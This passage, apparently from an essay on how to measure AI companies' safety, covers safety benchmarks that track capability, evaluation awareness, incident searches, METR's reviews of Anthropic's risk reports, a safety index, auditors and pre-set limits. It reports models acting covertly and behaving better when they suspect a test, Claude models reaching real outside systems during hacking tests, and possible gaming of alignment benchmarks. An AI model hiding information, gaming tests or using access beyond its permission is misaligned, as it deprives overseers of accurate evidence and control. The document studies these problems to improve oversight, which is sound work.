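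Counts of safety papers show which subjects companies neglect, but they are a poor measure of how much the research improves safety. One good method can be worth more than a hundred minor papers, and companies may keep some of the most useful work private because publishing it would help rivals or attackers. If a company paid researchers by the paper, they could split one result into three papers or describe a product improvement as safety research.

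Benchmarks, or standard tests, look more promising because they measure what a model does. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. The researchers collected dozens of models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores into a single capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The capability score accounted for about three-quarters of that variation. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

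Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and about the same for a test of moral judgement. A company could therefore announce progress on these "safety" benchmarks just by training a larger model. On a test of knowledge that could help people build weapons, the correlation was strongly negative, so more capable models looked less safe. Measures of social bias were much less correlated with capability.

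How a property is scored can matter as much as which property is measured. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The researchers found that one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, tracked capability almost perfectly, while another, calibration error, barely did. The Brier score also rewards a model for getting more answers right, so a model can improve on it without getting better at judging how likely it is to be right.

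A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in one respect, whatever the reason, and companies that are good at building capable models may also work harder on safety. The finding most weakens the claim that a company did something for safety that it wouldn't have done for sales. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report each benchmark's correlation with capability and prefer benchmarks with a low one. But a low correlation only shows that a test measures something other than general ability, which could be noise.

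Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which has become a more serious problem since 2024. Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model does not think it is being tested.

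Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) raised the same concern in a review of Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. Cotra (2026) makes a related point about training in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether their training made the models safer or taught them to game the benchmarks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same problem with reward models, but they had a gold score that showed when performance on the real goal began to fall, and nobody has one for alignment.

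Tests of dangerous abilities can also become too easy for the models being tested. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the 186-page risk report Anthropic published that month, notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated. Once models pass nearly every task, the test can no longer distinguish a model slightly past the danger line from one far past it.

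Counting safeguards has a similar weakness, because a company can count one that isn't working. According to the same blogger, Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anyone counting safeguards during that time would have counted the filter as if it had no gap.

### Incidents

Incident counts are closer to what people care about, but they depend heavily on how hard someone looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is unusually informative about this. During hacking tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems belonging to other organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet.

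Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad or worse.

A company that had stopped after the first search would have reported three incidents, and a company that never searched would have reported none. If the press and investors treat a low number as a sign of safety, they reward the company that didn't look. Aviation regulators have dealt with this by giving pilots some protection from penalties if they promptly report their own mistakes. AI companies have less reason to be frank, since reporting an incident can lead to a lawsuit, a protest or a fall in the share price.

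The count also depends on what people regard as an incident. Chakravorti and the charity Oxfam have assembled a register of 103 AI risks. It includes the cases of people whom a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor whose skills declined through relying on AI. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic file a "Public Risk Statement" about harms to people other than its shareholders. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills.

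A statement like that would cover harms that the company's safety reports tend to leave out. But many of the entries concern other companies' systems, and it would be hard to decide how much of a doctor's lost skill to attribute to Claude. A register of harms also omits benefits. If Claude helped a hundred doctors make better diagnoses but caused another to lose diagnostic skill, the register would include only the doctor who lost skill.

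Neither approach helps much with the worst outcomes. A company can run an intolerable risk for years without a disaster, as the arithmetic about spotless records showed, so someone has to estimate the risk of catastrophe in advance.

### What METR could confirm about Anthropic's risk

Anthropic now publishes such estimates in its risk reports. The August 2026 edition raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known misbehaviour would probably do little harm, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what remained.

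In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was indeed low as of July, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

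A company can rate a model low-risk because the model is too weak to do serious harm. It can get this rating without making any progress on making capable models safe. Similarly, a guard dog may be low-risk because it is a puppy, but that gives no reason to expect it to be safe when it grows up. The company loses this kind of safety by building stronger models, which is also how it gains revenue.

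METR's reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and couldn't go through the company's systems to check whether that version was accurate. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part, but it removed nothing and METR did not change any conclusions, so we can have some confidence that Anthropic didn't censor the criticism.

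In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different risk, that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could contribute to a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with Anthropic that this risk was very low but thought the evidence in Anthropic's February report was inadequate to establish it. Part of that evidence was a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

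By November METR had much better access, but the results became harder for outsiders to check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later Anthropic made its forward-looking declaration that it had met the threshold.

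METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day. METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern about research on speeding up AI, and METR at least had the right to disclose that there were redactions. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement without being able to check whether they would interpret the evidence differently.

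These reviews are among the best evidence available about any frontier company's safety, but they are mostly expert opinion. They don't include a risk figure that could be tracked each quarter alongside revenue, and "low" and "very low" are open to interpretation. If Anthropic's managers or shareholders came to treat a "low" rating as a condition for launching a model, the people writing the reports would face pressure to rate the risk as low.

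### Grading the companies against each other

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes grades that are easier to compare. For the summer 2026 edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators. They used public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, with discretion over how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The three leading companies did as follows:

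| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which covers plans and research for preventing AI from causing a global catastrophe. This may be because publishing a document is easier than controlling a superintelligence.

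OpenAI has fallen from C+ to C since the previous edition, but the drop shouldn't be given much weight. Its score was 2.28, and the boundary for a C+ seems to be 2.3. Assuming all seven experts graded every area and the areas counted equally, OpenAI would have kept its C+ with three of the 42 grades raised by one step, such as from C to C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

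The choice of indicators is a larger problem. Ten of the 37 concern information sharing and public messaging, so a company can raise its score by publishing more about its practices without changing them. Two other indicators are whether the company took part in the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company might reasonably refuse to sign because it thinks a ban would be unworkable or would help a less careful country, so the index partly measures agreement with the institute.

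The panel also marked Anthropic down for military work, even though the company refused the Pentagon's terms. That may be fair, but someone who thinks democracies need better weapons would count the same contracts in its favour. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. They assess a company's documents and practices more than the harm its models have caused.

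The institute recognises some of this. It calls companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" and criticises their safety frameworks for doing little to bind them. The index is still useful because the institute keeps most indicators the same between editions, which makes it harder for a company to drop a promise quietly. If large customers or insurers started using the grades, companies would have more reason to hire people to raise them. Those people would probably start with the survey and the missing documents, because these would take only a few weeks.

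### Several measures, and keeping them out of pay

All these measures can mislead, but in different ways. Suppose Tern has four measures of safety, each with a correlation of 0.5 with actual safety. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the four has a correlation of about 0.76. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the figure is only 0.59, and adding more measures of the same kind could never raise it above about 0.63. Four measures that all depend on what a company chooses to publish are likely to share much of their error. Tern would learn more by combining a risk report, an outside search for incidents and a confidential survey of its staff.

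Using several measures takes time and makes results harder to interpret. If incidents fall while assessed risk rises, someone has to decide which matters more, and managers may pick the measure that supports the launch they already want. They can also hide a bad result in a long list. Tern could limit this by naming the measures a year ahead and reporting all of them each time, including any it regrets choosing.

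Companies can also keep safety metrics out of pay, as Intermountain Healthcare did with its target for back pain. A safety researcher who earns the same whether a model passes or fails has less reason to choose an easy test. But most people at an AI company own shares, so their wealth already depends on a commercial measure. If none of their pay depends on safety, their financial incentives are only commercial.

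As a compromise, Microsoft decided in 2024, after serious security breaches, to base a third of the individual performance part of its top executives' bonuses on their cybersecurity work, as judged by a board committee. A committee's judgement is harder to game than a count of completed tests, but an executive can still charm the committee. Directors also have to spend a lot of time learning enough about the work to tell whether security is good or just well presented. Removing safety from formal bonuses doesn't remove every reward either, since managers can still promote the people whose tests never delay anything.

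### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can check whether a company's numbers are true and whether the company has left out anything important. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports in the Japanese news outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the six-person team has company hardware, desks and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can redact confidential information from the team's risk analysis but can't veto its publication. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

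*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors are backed by a government.

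Gyges wrote before METR's harsh review in October, which suggests that friendship hasn't made METR uncritical. The objection about authority is stronger. In May, METR said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in October it said much the same about another part of the company's case, but neither finding obliged Anthropic to hold back a model. An evaluator that depends on a company for access may also hesitate to publish something that would end that access, and a company can choose evaluators who are likely to be lenient. A regulator could reduce both problems by choosing the evaluators itself and charging the companies for them.

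Cotra worries that there is not yet enough to audit. Accountants can check a company's revenue because they have agreed rules for what counts as revenue. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could check. She wants companies to publish more of the evidence itself so that outsiders can argue about it and develop such standards. Some of that evidence would also help rivals or criminals, which is Anthropic's reason for giving it to a few evaluators in private. Both concerns are valid, but standards will develop slowly if only six outsiders can see the best evidence.

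### Limits fixed in advance

A company can also decide beforehand what result would make it stop. It then doesn't have to put a dollar value on safety when the launch date is close and a rival has just released something impressive. But the limit may be wrong. If Tern sets it too low, it wastes months and loses customers over a harmless model. If Tern sets it too high, everyone may assume a dangerous model is safe because it falls just below the limit.

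Limits also do little good if a company can move them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Safety Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". The companies can reply that they set the first limits when nobody knew much about the models those limits would apply to, and that keeping a bad rule would help no one.

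A delay before changes take effect would answer much of that objection. Tern could promise that any loosening of its limits would apply only to models whose training began at least six months later, while any tightening would apply at once. It could still correct its mistakes, but it couldn't change a standard eight days before a launch that depended on it. Tern might then game the tests instead of changing the limits, for example by making little effort to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities. That would be harder if an outside evaluator could rerun the tests.

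### A record of revenue given up

The revenue a company has given up for safety would be the most direct evidence that it can put its mission first. Amodei gave an informal record of this kind when he listed costly choices in his reply to Calvin. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices came at substantial cost, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled the company to make several of them. Amodei gave no dollar amounts, so readers can't tell which choices were really expensive.

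Estimating those amounts would require guessing at sales that never happened. If Tern delays a model by two months and forecasts that it would have earned $3 billion in that time, it can claim to have sacrificed $3 billion. But some customers will buy two months later, so the true loss may be $1 billion. Tern also has a strong incentive to make its forecast optimistic. It could limit the exaggeration by recording the forecast before it decides whether to delay, and by using the same forecast it gives its investors.

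A worse problem arises if people start to admire the total revenue a company has given up for safety. Suppose one safeguard costs $500 million in lost sales and another reduces the risk by just as much for $5 million. The first would look a hundred times better by this measure, though a sensible company would choose the second. Revenue given up measures how much a company is willing to pay for safety, but not how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

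The record would also have to include the safety requests that management refused. Say Tern's safety staff ask for 20 delays in a year. Management grants 18, at a total cost of $40 million, and refuses two that would have cost $3 billion. Tern can truthfully announce that it followed its safety team's advice 90% of the time, though weighted by cost the figure is about 1%. An outsider would most want to know about the two refusals.

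No frontier company is known to publish such a log, and a company's lawyers would probably advise against it. If one of the two models later did harm, the log would be evidence in court that management had heard a warning and weighed it against $3 billion. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic already tells investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Tern could let an outside evaluator read the log in confidence and publish only the totals, with granted and refused requests for delay listed separately. Its managers might then avoid recording the most awkward requests, so the evaluator would also need to talk to the people who had made them.
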